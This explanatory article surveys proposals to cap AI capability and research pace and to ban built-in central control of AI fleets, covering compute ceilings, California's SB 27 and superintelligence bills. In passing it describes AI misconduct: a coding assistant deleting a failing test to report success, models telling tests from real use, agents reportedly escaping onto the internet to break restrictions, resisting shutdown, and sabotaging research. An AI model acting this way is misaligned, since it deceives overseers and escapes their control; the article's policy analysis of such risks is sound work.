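# Capping the power of AI tools and banning embedded centralised control

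## What the proposal is and the reasoning behind it

Capping the power of AI tools and banning embedded centralised control is a two-part proposal for regulating artificial intelligence (AI). The cap legally limits how powerful an AI system may be. The ban forbids anyone to build AI tools or machines with a channel through which one party, human or machine, can command many of them at once. A chess program that runs on its owner's laptop would violate neither. A company would break the cap by training a model past the legal limit. It could break the ban even with modest technology, for example by selling a million delivery robots that all obey any instruction from one server.

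An AI tool, in this context, is an AI system that people use for tasks they set, and they decide how to use the results. With a translation program, for example, someone supplies the text and chooses what to do with the translation. An AI agent takes many steps toward a goal without a person approving each one. An agent told to arrange a trip compares flights, logs in to a travel site and pays. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies this ability to act directly on their surroundings as what separates agents from earlier AI models. The same underlying model can serve as a tool in one product and an agent in another, so a rule about tools soon has to deal with agents too.

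Both rules are meant to prevent an AI system, or a person commanding one, from gaining power that nobody else can check. In *Keep the Future Human*, an essay against building smarter-than-human AI, Aguirre (2025) argues that a superhuman system would have every incentive to improve itself further, and would become so much faster and more sophisticated than people that no one could meaningfully control it.

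People could use AI to seize power even if the AI always obeyed them. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* estimates that by 2030 AI companies could afford to run millions or billions of copies of an AI system, each working around the clock, if such systems became as efficient as the human brain. A leader with that workforce would depend much less on soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse an order. The routes to a coup that Forethought describes include AI systems loyal to an institution's leaders and systems with secret loyalties. Control of AI systems could also change hands suddenly, and *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* lists cases in which someone hacks the systems or seizes control of them by force.

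### Ability and reach

Both rules rest on the idea that large-scale harm requires ability and reach together. The cap limits ability, meaning what a system can work out or do well, and the ban limits reach, meaning how much of the world it can act on.

A brilliant adviser in a sealed room with no telephone, internet or visitors may know exactly how to bring down a country's electricity grid but has no way to do it. If a program little more sophisticated than a thermostat is connected to every power station in that country, one faulty update or stolen password can cause a national blackout. Reach therefore matters more than ability, because a system with enough reach needs very little ability to cause serious harm.

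Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) reach a similar view in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, which asks how a system's abilities turn into consequential action. They name capability, autonomy and access as the combination that matters for a system acting on its own, and they observe that a narrow ability can become consequential when it works through a powerful interface. They also correct the picture of the sealed room by pointing out that even a system that only produces text has some influence if people rely on its recommendations. Sealing a system off so completely that nobody could consult it would make it harmless but also useless. If ten million people consult it, it has some reach even without a connection to any other system.

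Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, turns the argument into a formula. He gives an agent a score between 0 and 1 for intelligence (I), for knowledge it can act on (K) and for control (C), by which he means the set of actions it is able and permitted to take. Its impact on the world is then

impact = I × K × C + K × C + C.

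The three parts represent different ways of having an effect: working out something new and acting on it, following a known recipe, and simply being in control. Because C appears in every part, an agent with no control has no impact, however intelligent it is. Some invented numbers show how large the differences can be. If the adviser scores 0.9 for intelligence and for knowledge, and 0.01 for control because a few readers act on its advice, its impact is about 0.03. If the power-station program scores 0.1 for intelligence, 0.2 for knowledge and 0.9 for control, its impact is about 1.1, some forty times as much.

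Luuk describes the sum as an accounting device, and it should not be treated as a measurement. The formula partly assumes that control matters more than intelligence, because an extra unit of control always adds at least one unit of impact, whereas an extra unit of intelligence adds K × C, which can never exceed one. Anyone who doubts that assumption will doubt the formula too. Sienicki and Sienicki refuse to multiply such factors into one universal equation, because a malicious user can do great damage with a system that has hardly any autonomy.

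Luuk also simulated the effect of chokepoints, which are steps that an AI system cannot complete without separate authorisation, usually from a person or an independent body. An everyday example is a bank payment that needs a second officer's signature. In the simulation, agents search for useful discoveries among a much larger number of dead ends, and each test takes the same time for every agent. Intelligence is the probability of picking the best available option instead of a random one, set at 0.1 for the ordinary agent and 0.9 for the superintelligent one. In a fast digital setting without chokepoints, the superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times faster on average. When Luuk put long authorisation delays on the steps that unlocked the most other steps, the advantage shrank to 2.8 times. The superintelligent agent had spent little time on dead ends, so the delays made up a much larger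 share of its total time than of the ordinary agent's.

The finding supports limits on reach, but only for chokepoints that agents cannot evade. In Luuk's model, a chokepoint is a delay that every agent must wait out, and no agent can trick the official or find a way around it.

### Limiting what a system can do, or shaping what it wants

The danger an AI system poses depends on its aims as well as its ability and reach. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) compares six such risks along seven dimensions, including intent, competency and reach. A powerful system with wide reach and good aims might do no harm. Alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its makers and users intend, including when no one is checking. A coding assistant that deletes a failing test so it can report success is a small example of misalignment.

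The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew the relevant line in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Capability control means avoiding bad outcomes by limiting what an AI can do. *Superintelligence 13*, from an online reading guide to the book, lists its main varieties:

- boxing, which restricts the AI's contact with the outside world;
- incentive methods, which arrange the AI's surroundings so that cooperation pays;
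- stunting, which limits its abilities or its information;
- tripwires, which shut the system down if it crosses some boundary.

Motivation selection means choosing the AI's goals. The next instalment, *Superintelligence 14*, explains that a designer might write human values into the system directly, give it modest goals that don't extend to the wider world, or give it a procedure for finding out what people value. A designer could also start with a mind that already has decent motives and make it smarter.

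Both rules are forms of what Bostrom calls capability control. The cap is stunting imposed by law. The ban is closer to boxing, since it removes channels through which a system could act, but it goes beyond Bostrom's scheme because it also restricts people. His methods are for developers who want an AI to carry out their wishes. A hundred thousand drones that obey a general perfectly already carry out his wishes, and they are a serious danger to everyone else in the country. Aguirre argues more broadly that many of the dangers he describes would remain even if alignment were solved.

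This is why a legislature could write either rule today. Regulators can count the operations used to build a system, or check whether one server controls a fleet of robots, without knowing the system's goals. Giving a machine good values would require people to work out what those values are and code them precisely, and no one has a dependable way to do either. A cap on tested abilities still depends partly on alignment, however, because it relies on models showing their real abilities in tests. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models now more often distinguish a test from real use.

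Capability control would also have to start early. According to a summary of Bostrom's argument published by the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, people would have to put either kind of method in place before an AI becomes superintelligent, because the AI might be impossible to constrain afterwards.

### The vocabulary of a cap

Many proposals for a cap start from computing, which can be counted. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as a multiplication, and FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. Training compute is the total number of operations that developers use to build a model. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports an estimate that the largest training runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations per second, would need to run for about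 116 days without pause to perform that many.

Inference is running a finished model to produce answers or actions, as when a chatbot replies to a question. It used to look like a minor part of the total computing an AI system needs. But Bengio and colleagues report large gains on hard reasoning tasks when models use more computing at this stage, so a regulator can no longer rely on training compute alone to judge how capable a system will be in use.

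A frontier model is one of the most capable at a given time, and laws often define the category by training compute. A model at the frontier in 2025 may be ordinary two years later, partly because of algorithmic progress, meaning better methods that reach the same ability with less computing. If a better training method achieves with 10^25 FLOP what used to take 10^26, a ceiling between those two figures no longer prevents developers from training a model with that ability. *The Closing Window* (2026) therefore pairs a ceiling on training compute with restrictions on research that would weaken the ceiling.

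Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama models, are those whose developers publish the numerical parameters, so anyone with the hardware can run and alter them. Casper and colleagues estimate that these models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the ability. Once such a model is released, no later law can recall the copies.

A capability cap is a legal limit on how powerful an AI system may be, measured by computing power, tested abilities or design properties. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a cap based on design properties. It would set maximum "agency levels" for systems built on large language models and require developers to stop developing or deploying systems that exceed them. A pace cap limits how fast developers may improve their models, without setting a fixed ceiling. For example, a law could allow a developer to at most double its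 training compute each year.

### What "embedded centralised control" means

The working definition of embedded centralised control, which has no settled legal meaning, is a built-in channel through which one party can direct, alter or disable many AI tools or machines at once. A carmaker that can stop every car it has ever sold with one command has this control, but a mechanic who can stop only the car in the garage does not. The channel must also be built in, so a government that orders a thousand factories to halt their robots is not using embedded control, because it is relying on the law and the factories' managers can still refuse.

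Related ideas have made more progress with legislators. According to Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), loss of control over AI appears in California's Senate Bill 53, in a bill from two US senators and in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. But Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain that writers discuss loss of control at length without first establishing what control is. Tech Policy Press' *To Have Democracy, We Must Contest Data* quotes and criticises a "red line" proposed by The Future Society, which would ban AI systems able to act in ways that unduly increase their own influence, resources or control. That wording would cover a machine that seizes power but not an owner who permanently holds a master switch.

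Some safety devices could fall under the definition of embedded centralised control. One example is on-chip control, a function built into an AI chip that reports on, limits or stops the chip's use. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes a version that slows selected AI workloads and that software cannot bypass. Whether it counts as embedded centralised control depends on who holds the keys and how many chips those keys control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) warns that remote kill switches can introduce security risks and openings for manipulation.

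The two rules come from separate debates. Proposals for a cap mostly come from people worried about losing control of AI. Examples include Aguirre's limits on computing and *Taking control* (2023), which proposes a global ceiling under a single multinational institution. The worry behind the ban, that one party could command everything, comes more from the literature on coups and concentrated power. No known bill or paper combines the cap and the ban.

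Luuk comes closest to this proposal. He wants governments to require separate approvals for critical actions and developers to keep models in an advisory role by default, and he gives limits on intelligence a much lower priority. He argues that if AI improves itself within days, no operator can reduce a running system's intelligence in time, and if it improves slowly, limits on control and knowledge also have time to work. The first point doesn't count against a statutory cap, which applies before anyone trains the system. His other objection, that a weakened system is less useful and someone else may build the strong one anyway, is harder to answer. Still, Luuk grants that lower intelligence substantially delayed progress in every scenario he simulated.

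The disagreement is over whether a sufficiently capable agent could take control of systems it was never given control of. One possibility is that every complex system contains some flaw that leads to its most important controls, and that a superintelligent agent will find it. Luuk doubts this, because the agent would also need the information and access to exploit the flaw, and would have to act before defenders responded. He concedes that if it is true, limits on control are ultimately futile and only alignment can help. A cap could also help, provided it kept anyone from building an agent that good at finding flaws. But a cap does nothing about the mediocre program controlling the power stations, which is the reason for having the ban as well.

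## Limits on computing power and on the pace of research

A legislature that wants to cap the power of AI systems needs a way to measure it, and most proposals use computation as the measure. Aguirre gives the main reason in *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*. Software is easy to copy, alter and send across borders, but a warehouse full of chips is not. An inspector can also calculate total computation by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and the hours they ran, which is simpler than any known way to measure intelligence.

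Computing on this scale is also scarce and expensive, and Aguirre compares it to enriched uranium. Only one company, ASML, makes the machines that etch advanced AI chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips. The research group Epoch AI argues in *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* that increasing computing power by several more orders of magnitude would cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that larger projects take longer to get from planning to product. A high enough limit would therefore affect a handful of very large companies but not universities or small firms.

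A compute limit also lets a regulator refuse a training run before it starts. A developer must choose the model's size and the amount of training data in advance, and the regulator can use those two numbers to estimate how much computing the run will need. A test of abilities requires a model that already exists, which someone could steal or misuse before the results come in.

### Estimating a training run

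Developers estimate the computing for a planned run with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of words it learns from. The 6 is roughly the number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. To predict the next token, the chips multiply an input by the parameter and add the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

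Suppose a developer plans a model with 10^12 (one trillion) active parameters and 2 × 10^13 (twenty trillion) training tokens. Only active parameters count, because many large models use just some of their parameters for any one token. The run needs

6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The developer has 20,000 chips, each able to perform 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or each other, so we assume they reach 40% of full speed. Together they perform 20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 8 × 10^18 FLOP/s, and the run takes 1.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 174 days.

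An inspector can also do this calculation in reverse. If a company declares a run of 10^25 FLOP but used 20,000 of these chips for training nonstop for half a year, either the declaration is false or the company also trained something else.

The formula covers only the main training run. It leaves out failed experiments, the computing used to produce artificial training data, and later rounds in which the model practises on problems and learns from its successes. A law has to specify which of these count, and the choice can change the total a great deal.

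### Two proposed ceilings

In *Taking control*, a paper addressed to the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit, Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a global ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which they described as around the size of ChatGPT. Only a multinational institution that they wanted governments to create could exceed it. They also proposed a lower "danger threshold". If a company's model fell between the two figures, the company would have to convince a regulator, with positive evidence, that the model kept the risk of human extinction acceptably low. They conceded that AI experts do not know how to produce such evidence, so in practice companies could not build models in that range either until someone finds out how.

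The 174-day run uses 120 times as much computation as that ceiling allows, and the same 20,000 chips would reach the ceiling in about 35 hours. The largest runs of 2025 probably used more than a hundred times the limit. The figure is now mainly of historical interest, because a government that adopted it today would ban companies from training models weaker than some that people have used for years.

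In 2025, Aguirre proposed a much higher ceiling of 10^27 FLOP on the total computation contributing to any output of an AI model, more than any training run had used at the time. The 174-day run uses about an eighth of that amount. The developer would need almost four years to reach the ceiling with its 20,000 chips, or 174 days with about 167,000 chips.

Aguirre's count covers more than the formula does. In the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*, he asks auditors to start from a model's output and trace back every computation that could have changed it. This includes training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), data preparation and the computation behind any other AI model that supplied training material. Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train a large model, then trains a small one on the large model's answers with only 10^24 FLOP, a technique called distillation.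 The usual method would give the small model a count 500 times lower than the large model's, but Aguirre's would give it a slightly higher one, because it includes all of the large model's computation.

The tracing stops wherever a person has made a significant change to the material. If a company trains several versions and a person discards all but one, the discarded versions don't count either. This makes sense for a rule about what one model contains, but it would let a company run thousands of experiments under the ceiling without using up any of its allowance, as long as people did the discarding.

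Aguirre's second ceiling, 10^20 FLOP/s, applies to running a model. It limits the computation used to produce each output, divided by the time between outputs. For a single model working steadily, he says, this rate is approximately the speed of the whole cluster of chips running it. He estimates that about 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips run a model at 10^18 FLOP/s, so the ceiling corresponds to about 100,000 of them.

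A single conversation would use far less computing power than the ceiling allows. Running a model, unlike training it, doesn't adjust the parameters, so it takes only about two operations per active parameter for each token. A model with a trillion active parameters that writes 100 tokens a second therefore uses 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and 500,000 such conversations could run at once before reaching the ceiling. The limit mostly restricts very large numbers of copies, or a system that uses an enormous amount of computing for each step.

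It is harder to decide whether to add together half a million separate conversations. Under Aguirre's definition, the computations for one user's homework question and another user's recipe are counted separately if neither affects the other, but his approximation uses the speed of the whole cluster. If regulators add up every conversation, they will restrict popular services along with powerful ones. To add up only the copies that work together, they would have to find out which copies exchange messages, which is much harder than counting chips.

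Aguirre calls a compute limit a somewhat blunt tool, because computing power is only a proxy for ability, and ability is only a proxy for risk. He thinks a limit probably won't prevent systems capable of serious disruption unless it is quite low. A model specialised in virology might be dangerous at a small fraction of 10^27 FLOP, so he suggests treating such models more strictly. He would also let an international agency lower the limit as better training methods produce more ability from the same computing power, or raise it if developers could guarantee that larger systems were safe.

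### Thresholds in current law

The laws that already contain compute figures use them more mildly. A developer may cross the figure but then takes on extra duties.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. It can argue that its model doesn't pose such risks. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define a frontier model. They require large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

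These duties concern disclosure and preparation. According to a California Assembly analysis of SB 53, the catastrophes that the bill addresses include single incidents in which a model contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon. The law sets no limit on how capable a model may become. An Assembly analysis of an earlier draft explained that developers had to disclose whether they could still shut down a model in an emergency. The draft did not require them to keep that ability.

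The table shows when the 20,000 chips in the example would reach each figure.

| Rule | Figure | Time to reach it | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Taking control* (proposal) | 10^24 FLOP | 35 hours | The developer must stop |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | 14 days | Extra duties apply |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | 145 days | Extra duties apply to large developers |
| Aguirre (proposal) | 10^27 FLOP | almost 4 years | The developer must stop |

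The run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would therefore be legal in Brussels, Sacramento and Albany, with paperwork.

A badly chosen number does more harm in a ceiling than in a reporting threshold. If a threshold is too low, some companies have to file unnecessary reports. If a ceiling is too low, it outlaws useful products, and if it is too high, it permits the systems it was meant to prevent. This helps to explain why legislators have agreed on thresholds first. Thresholds can also prepare for a ceiling, because a regulator can't enforce a maximum without knowing how much computing power companies use. Aguirre proposes that developers report any model above 10^25 FLOP in training or 10^18 FLOP/s in operation, well below his two ceilings. A 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, similarly required reports on training runs above 10^26 FLOP.

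Compute figures can also help determine when developers are liable for harm. Aguirre wants developers of highly capable, general and autonomous systems to be liable for any damage, even if they were not careless. A developer could face only ordinary liability if it showed that its model stayed under a compute threshold no more than a tenth of the ceilings.

### Slowing the research

Neither a ceiling nor a threshold limits how quickly developers may improve their systems. Under a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, a company could improve its methods as fast as it liked and release a better model every month. Concern about the pace of research has grown as AI systems have taken over more of it. If each model helps to build a more capable successor, a process called recursive self-improvement, progress could become too fast for anyone to test one system before the next arrives. According to IFP, a think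 tank in Washington, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination.

On 7 December 2026, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, to cap the pace of AI research. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) names the bill's sponsors as the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that Becker blamed the race between companies for "nonstop acceleration that is eclipsing safety checks". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke beside him, said that companies knew of basic safety practices but largely left them out because none was willing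 to fall behind. If he is right, a limit on all the leading companies would let each of them slow down without falling behind the others.

*Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the bill's two main mechanisms, which would both take effect on 1 April 2027. The first would cap the share of computing power that a company may use for frontier AI research and development, including training, experiments and running AI agents for research. The second would make a company wait after it last changes a model's parameters before it may use that model to automate frontier research. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, recently used the term "waiting period" for a delay of this kind. Legislators have not yet set the percentage or the length of the wait, so nobody can say how strict the bill would be.

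Suppose the cap were 30% and a company owned 500,000 chips. It could use 150,000 for research, and would have to use the other 350,000 for serving customers or safety work, or leave them idle. The 20,000-chip run would fit easily within the research allowance. If the company bought another 500,000 chips and found customers for most of them, the allowance would double to 300,000. The cap therefore doesn't rule out any particular model, and research can keep growing as long as the rest of the business grows with it.

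The waiting period restricts how a company uses a finished model. If the wait were six months and a company finished a model on 1 June, it could sell the model that day. It could also test it, train it further or use it for safety and security. Until 1 December, however, its engineers could not have the model run frontier research for them or use its output to materially improve their frontier training methods. If the company changed the model's parameters on 1 September, the six months would start again.

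The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland belongs to, had proposed similar measures in August in *How to pace the US frontier*. It suggested that companies use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and 25% for safety research whose code and results they publish, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. As an alternative, it suggested allowing only models at least nine months old to do or assist AI research.

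These measures slow research at different stages. While people still do most of the thinking, having to use last year's model slows researchers only a little, but a cut in computing slows them immediately because they can run fewer experiments. Once AI systems do nearly all of the work, the speed of research depends heavily on how good those systems are, so having to use an old model slows a company more. The AI Futures Project considers the later slowdown more valuable, because the systems are then more dangerous and also more useful for safety research. It criticises a constant cap on computing because most of the delay comes while the systems are still relatively weak. SB 27 would partly meet that criticism by imposing both a cap and a waiting period.

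A waiting period has other advantages, according to the project's analysis. It delays the point at which an AI system is both able to sabotage research and in a position to do so, for example by shaping the next model to share its own aims. Outsiders would also use a new model before it began to speed up research inside the company, so the public would have some time to respond. People who doubt that AI will ever accelerate its own development might accept the rule too, since they would expect it to burden companies very little.

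### Who the bill covers

SB 27 would apply its cap and its waiting period to "very large frontier developers". According to Lifland and colleagues, these are companies that spent more than $1 billion on frontier research over the past twelve months, counting computing and staff pay, and have trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Focal News reports that Becker expects the bill to cover the five fastest-moving companies, though he did not name them. Both limits concern frontier models, which the bill defines as foundation models (general-purpose models adapted to many uses) trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A companion bill, AB 1, would use the same figure to expand SB 53, as Mowshowitz (2026) explains in *RTFB*.

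The companies would publish monthly "frontier visibility reports" showing how they divide their computing power, how capable their frontier models are, and how much their employees think AI speeds up their work. From July 2027 the California Office of Emergency Services could slow AI progress in other ways or require a minimum amount of computing for safety. The office would also review the cap and the waiting period every quarter. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* adds that the office would have to make formal findings and consider less burdensome options before it acted. Mowshowitz reads the bill as also allowing absolute limits on capability, so the office might eventually turn the cap on pace into such a limit.

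Mowshowitz supports the bill but says he would not have endorsed one like it a year earlier, for fear that officials would carry it out badly or too aggressively. He now thinks self-improving AI could be less than a year away and that the risk of bad implementation is worth taking. Some employees of the companies it would regulate agree with him, including Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, whom he quotes in support of both bills. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, has mixed feelings about SB 27 because he worries about capping a fraction of computing.

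An obvious objection to a pace cap that one state or country adopts alone is that companies in other countries would not face it. The AI Futures Project replies that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent, because they would have less capable American models to distil and fewer advanced methods to steal. That would narrow the disadvantage, but only to the extent that Chinese progress depends on American work.

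### Weak points in SB 27

The most detailed criticism so far comes from people who want the bill to pass. Lifland and colleagues advised the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and remain in discussion with it. They hope the bill could gain a year or so, on quite optimistic assumptions. Nearly all of their objections are that the bill is too weak, so their analysis is useful for finding loopholes, but readers can learn little from it about what the bill would cost the companies or their customers.

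Lifland and colleagues are mainly concerned about the exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. A company could do its research with models just under this limit, which would face no waiting period. By the formula, training a model with 10^11 active parameters on 1.6 × 10^13 tokens takes 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which the 20,000 chips in the example could finish in two weeks. Lifland and colleagues think that training methods are probably improving fast enough for a new model of this kind to outperform the older, larger models that companies could use after a wait of several months. In that case the waiting period would do little to slow self-improvement. They also fear that research on small models would escape the cap on computing.

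They recommend removing or revising the exemption. Small companies would probably lose little from this, because the $1 billion spending test already leaves them out. A definition of training compute like Aguirre's would help with models distilled from larger ones, but not with models that are small because their developers found a better method.

The spending test may have a similar gap. Only research on models above 10^25 FLOP counts towards the $1 billion, so a company that moved enough of its research to smaller models might no longer count as a very large frontier developer, and the cap would not apply to it.

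Companies could also manipulate the measure itself, because the bill counts operations and each developer chooses how to count them. Suppose a company has 100,000 older chips, which its method rates at 10^15 FLOP/s, and 100,000 newer ones rated at 2 × 10^15. It would report that research takes a third of its computing if it does all its research on the older chips, and two thirds if it uses the newer ones. If the newer chips are not twice as useful for its experiments, the company can lower its reported share by moving research to the older chips, without giving up much research. Lifland and colleagues point out that developers with a wider mix of chips have more room to do this, which makes the rule unfair as well as easy to evade.

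Research could also move outside the company. A start-up could use a leading developer's newest model for AI research without any waiting period, and none of its work would count towards the developer's cap. The developer might then obtain the results, for instance through a purchase or a partnership. In August the AI Futures Project had anticipated part of this problem. It wanted companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside or train on their customers' data.

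Independent evaluators would not have to check the visibility reports until 1 October 2028, eighteen months after the cap takes effect, and the regulator could not audit companies in the meantime. Until then, the state would depend on figures that companies produced by methods they had chosen themselves. Lifland and colleagues expect AI systems to surpass human AI researchers in 2027, and the earliest of their median forecasts is May. If those forecasts are roughly right, outside checks would begin a year or more after the period that the bill is meant to slow, and even the cap itself, which starts in April 2027, might come too late. Readers who expect slower progress will worry less about these dates, but they also have less reason to want a pace cap this urgently.

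The penalties are civil, and only the attorney general could seek them. A court could order a company to stop, or fine it up to $1 million or a percentage of its worldwide annual revenue per violation per day, whichever is greater. One continuing violation at $1 million a day would cost $365 million a year. A company that spends well over a billion dollars a year on research might decide to pay. A fine based on revenue could be far larger, but legislators have left the percentage blank too.

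Finally, the waiting period depends on judgements about what counts as research. If an engineer asks a new model to repair a fault in the software that feeds data to a training run, people could disagree about whether that automates frontier research or materially improves how the company trains its models. Lifland and colleagues like the bill's definition but think it may need to be more specific before anyone can enforce it. The exception for safety work raises the same difficulty. Companies know far more about their own projects than a regulator does, and the AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with greater capability. But it thinks auditors who can see what a model is doing could learn, with some practice, to tell permitted uses from forbidden ones.

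## Limits on what AI tools can do

A law could forbid particular abilities or designs instead of capping computation. Such a rule could cover a small but dangerous model that falls under a compute ceiling, and exempt a large harmless one. But legislators would have to define the ability precisely enough for a court to apply, and regulators would need a way to find out whether a model has it. Lawmakers in Washington and London proposed rules of this kind in 2026, and so did Microsoft.

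### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. The bill would permanently ban anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their summary of the bill, counts a system as superintelligence if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, which includes overthrowing or undermining the US government.

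Developers of advanced AI would also have to stop work until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules for reviewing models. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reports that advanced systems would then need federal approval before deployment. The pause would have no fixed end date because it depends on how quickly the government can set up the agency. For comparison, the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to taking effect, according to *Keep the Future Human*.

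The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. A company that broke the rules or tried to get around them would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means the state dissolves the company. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

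The sponsors' main argument is that companies are already losing control of their systems. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, cites an incident in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Congress that Republicans control.

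### Whether the ban already covers present models

The definition based on human performance doesn't specify which humans a model must match, or how many tasks make a broad range. Suppose the agency tested a model on 100 cognitive tasks, from translating a contract to planning a clinical trial, and it did as well as a typical adult on 95 of them but as well as a leading specialist on only 40. The model would be an illegal superintelligence if the agency compared it with typical adults, but would probably be lawful if the agency compared it with specialists.

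The leading models of 2026 would almost certainly be illegal under the typical-adult standard. They translate dozens of languages, write working software, answer legal and medical questions and solve research problems in mathematics, and hardly any adult can do all of that. Some models from a few years earlier might be illegal too. Read literally, the bill would require the agency to supervise the destruction of products that people use every day.

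The sponsors presumably don't intend the permanent ban to cover every advanced system, because the bill also pauses advanced AI development separately, and the pause would add little if the ban were that broad. A court might therefore read the definition more narrowly, but a developer who risks 20 years in prison would not want to rely on that. American courts can also strike down a criminal law if it is too vague for ordinary people to know what it forbids.

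Cappelletti words the definition slightly differently, saying it covers a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability. Without the word "match", a system that only equalled people would be legal. This would make little difference to present models under the typical-adult standard, because they already far exceed it on many tasks. The choice of comparison group matters much more than whether the definition includes "match".

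The definition based on disempowerment is closer to the harm that the sponsors fear. It would not cover a program that translated better than every human translator but could do nothing else. However, nobody can safely test a model by letting it try to overthrow a government. The agency would have to decide whether a model's lesser abilities, such as breaking into computers or deceiving officials, together make it that dangerous.

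It is also unclear what would happen to a model that merely resisted being switched off. The press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders lists systems with this ability among those the bill would ban, but according to the summary, the agency would supervise the ability's removal. The difference could determine whether a developer must repair a model or destroy it.

### The British bill and Microsoft's named capabilities

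A few weeks before the American bill appeared, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the UK Parliament. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted the bill. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, it targets systems that could seriously damage British security through their ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities".

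This definition makes no comparison with human performance, so a brilliant mathematics program would be lawful as long as it could not overpower or evade the authorities. Read literally, it might cover a modestly intelligent system connected to enough critical machinery. Testing a system against this definition is difficult for the same reason as with the American definition based on disempowerment. The British bill partly deals with this by also monitoring and restricting the precursors of superintelligence, so that officials could act before a dangerous system existed. Offenders could face large fines or prison. The bill would also oblige the government to seek a global ban. However, it is a private member's bill, and these very rarely become law.

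On 8 December 2026, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published a call for new laws. Smith (2026), in *AI safety can't wait*, observed that AI systems had defied instructions during the preceding year. Tilo (2026), in *Microsoft calls for 'legal limits' on dangerous AI tools*, reports that Smith singled out two abilities. He wants clear limits on private parties' deployment of AI tools designed to break encryption, because AI may make this possible sooner than quantum computers would. He also wants to ban AI systems from building ever more capable successors with unlimited computing and no meaningful human oversight.

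A short list of this kind is much easier to obey than a ban on matching human performance. A company that sells translation software knows that its product doesn't break encryption. Microsoft already uses such a list internally. Its *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes "tracked high-risk capabilities" that trigger extra checks. One of these is giving significant help to someone developing chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

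However, the wording of both limits leaves gaps. A general model might learn enough mathematics to break encryption even though nobody designed it to, and a rule based on the designer's purpose would not cover it. The limit on self-improvement applies only when computing is unlimited and oversight is absent. A company could set a very large computing budget, have a manager sign off each new model, and argue that the rule did not apply. California's proposed waiting period would restrict the same kind of research even if a manager oversaw it.

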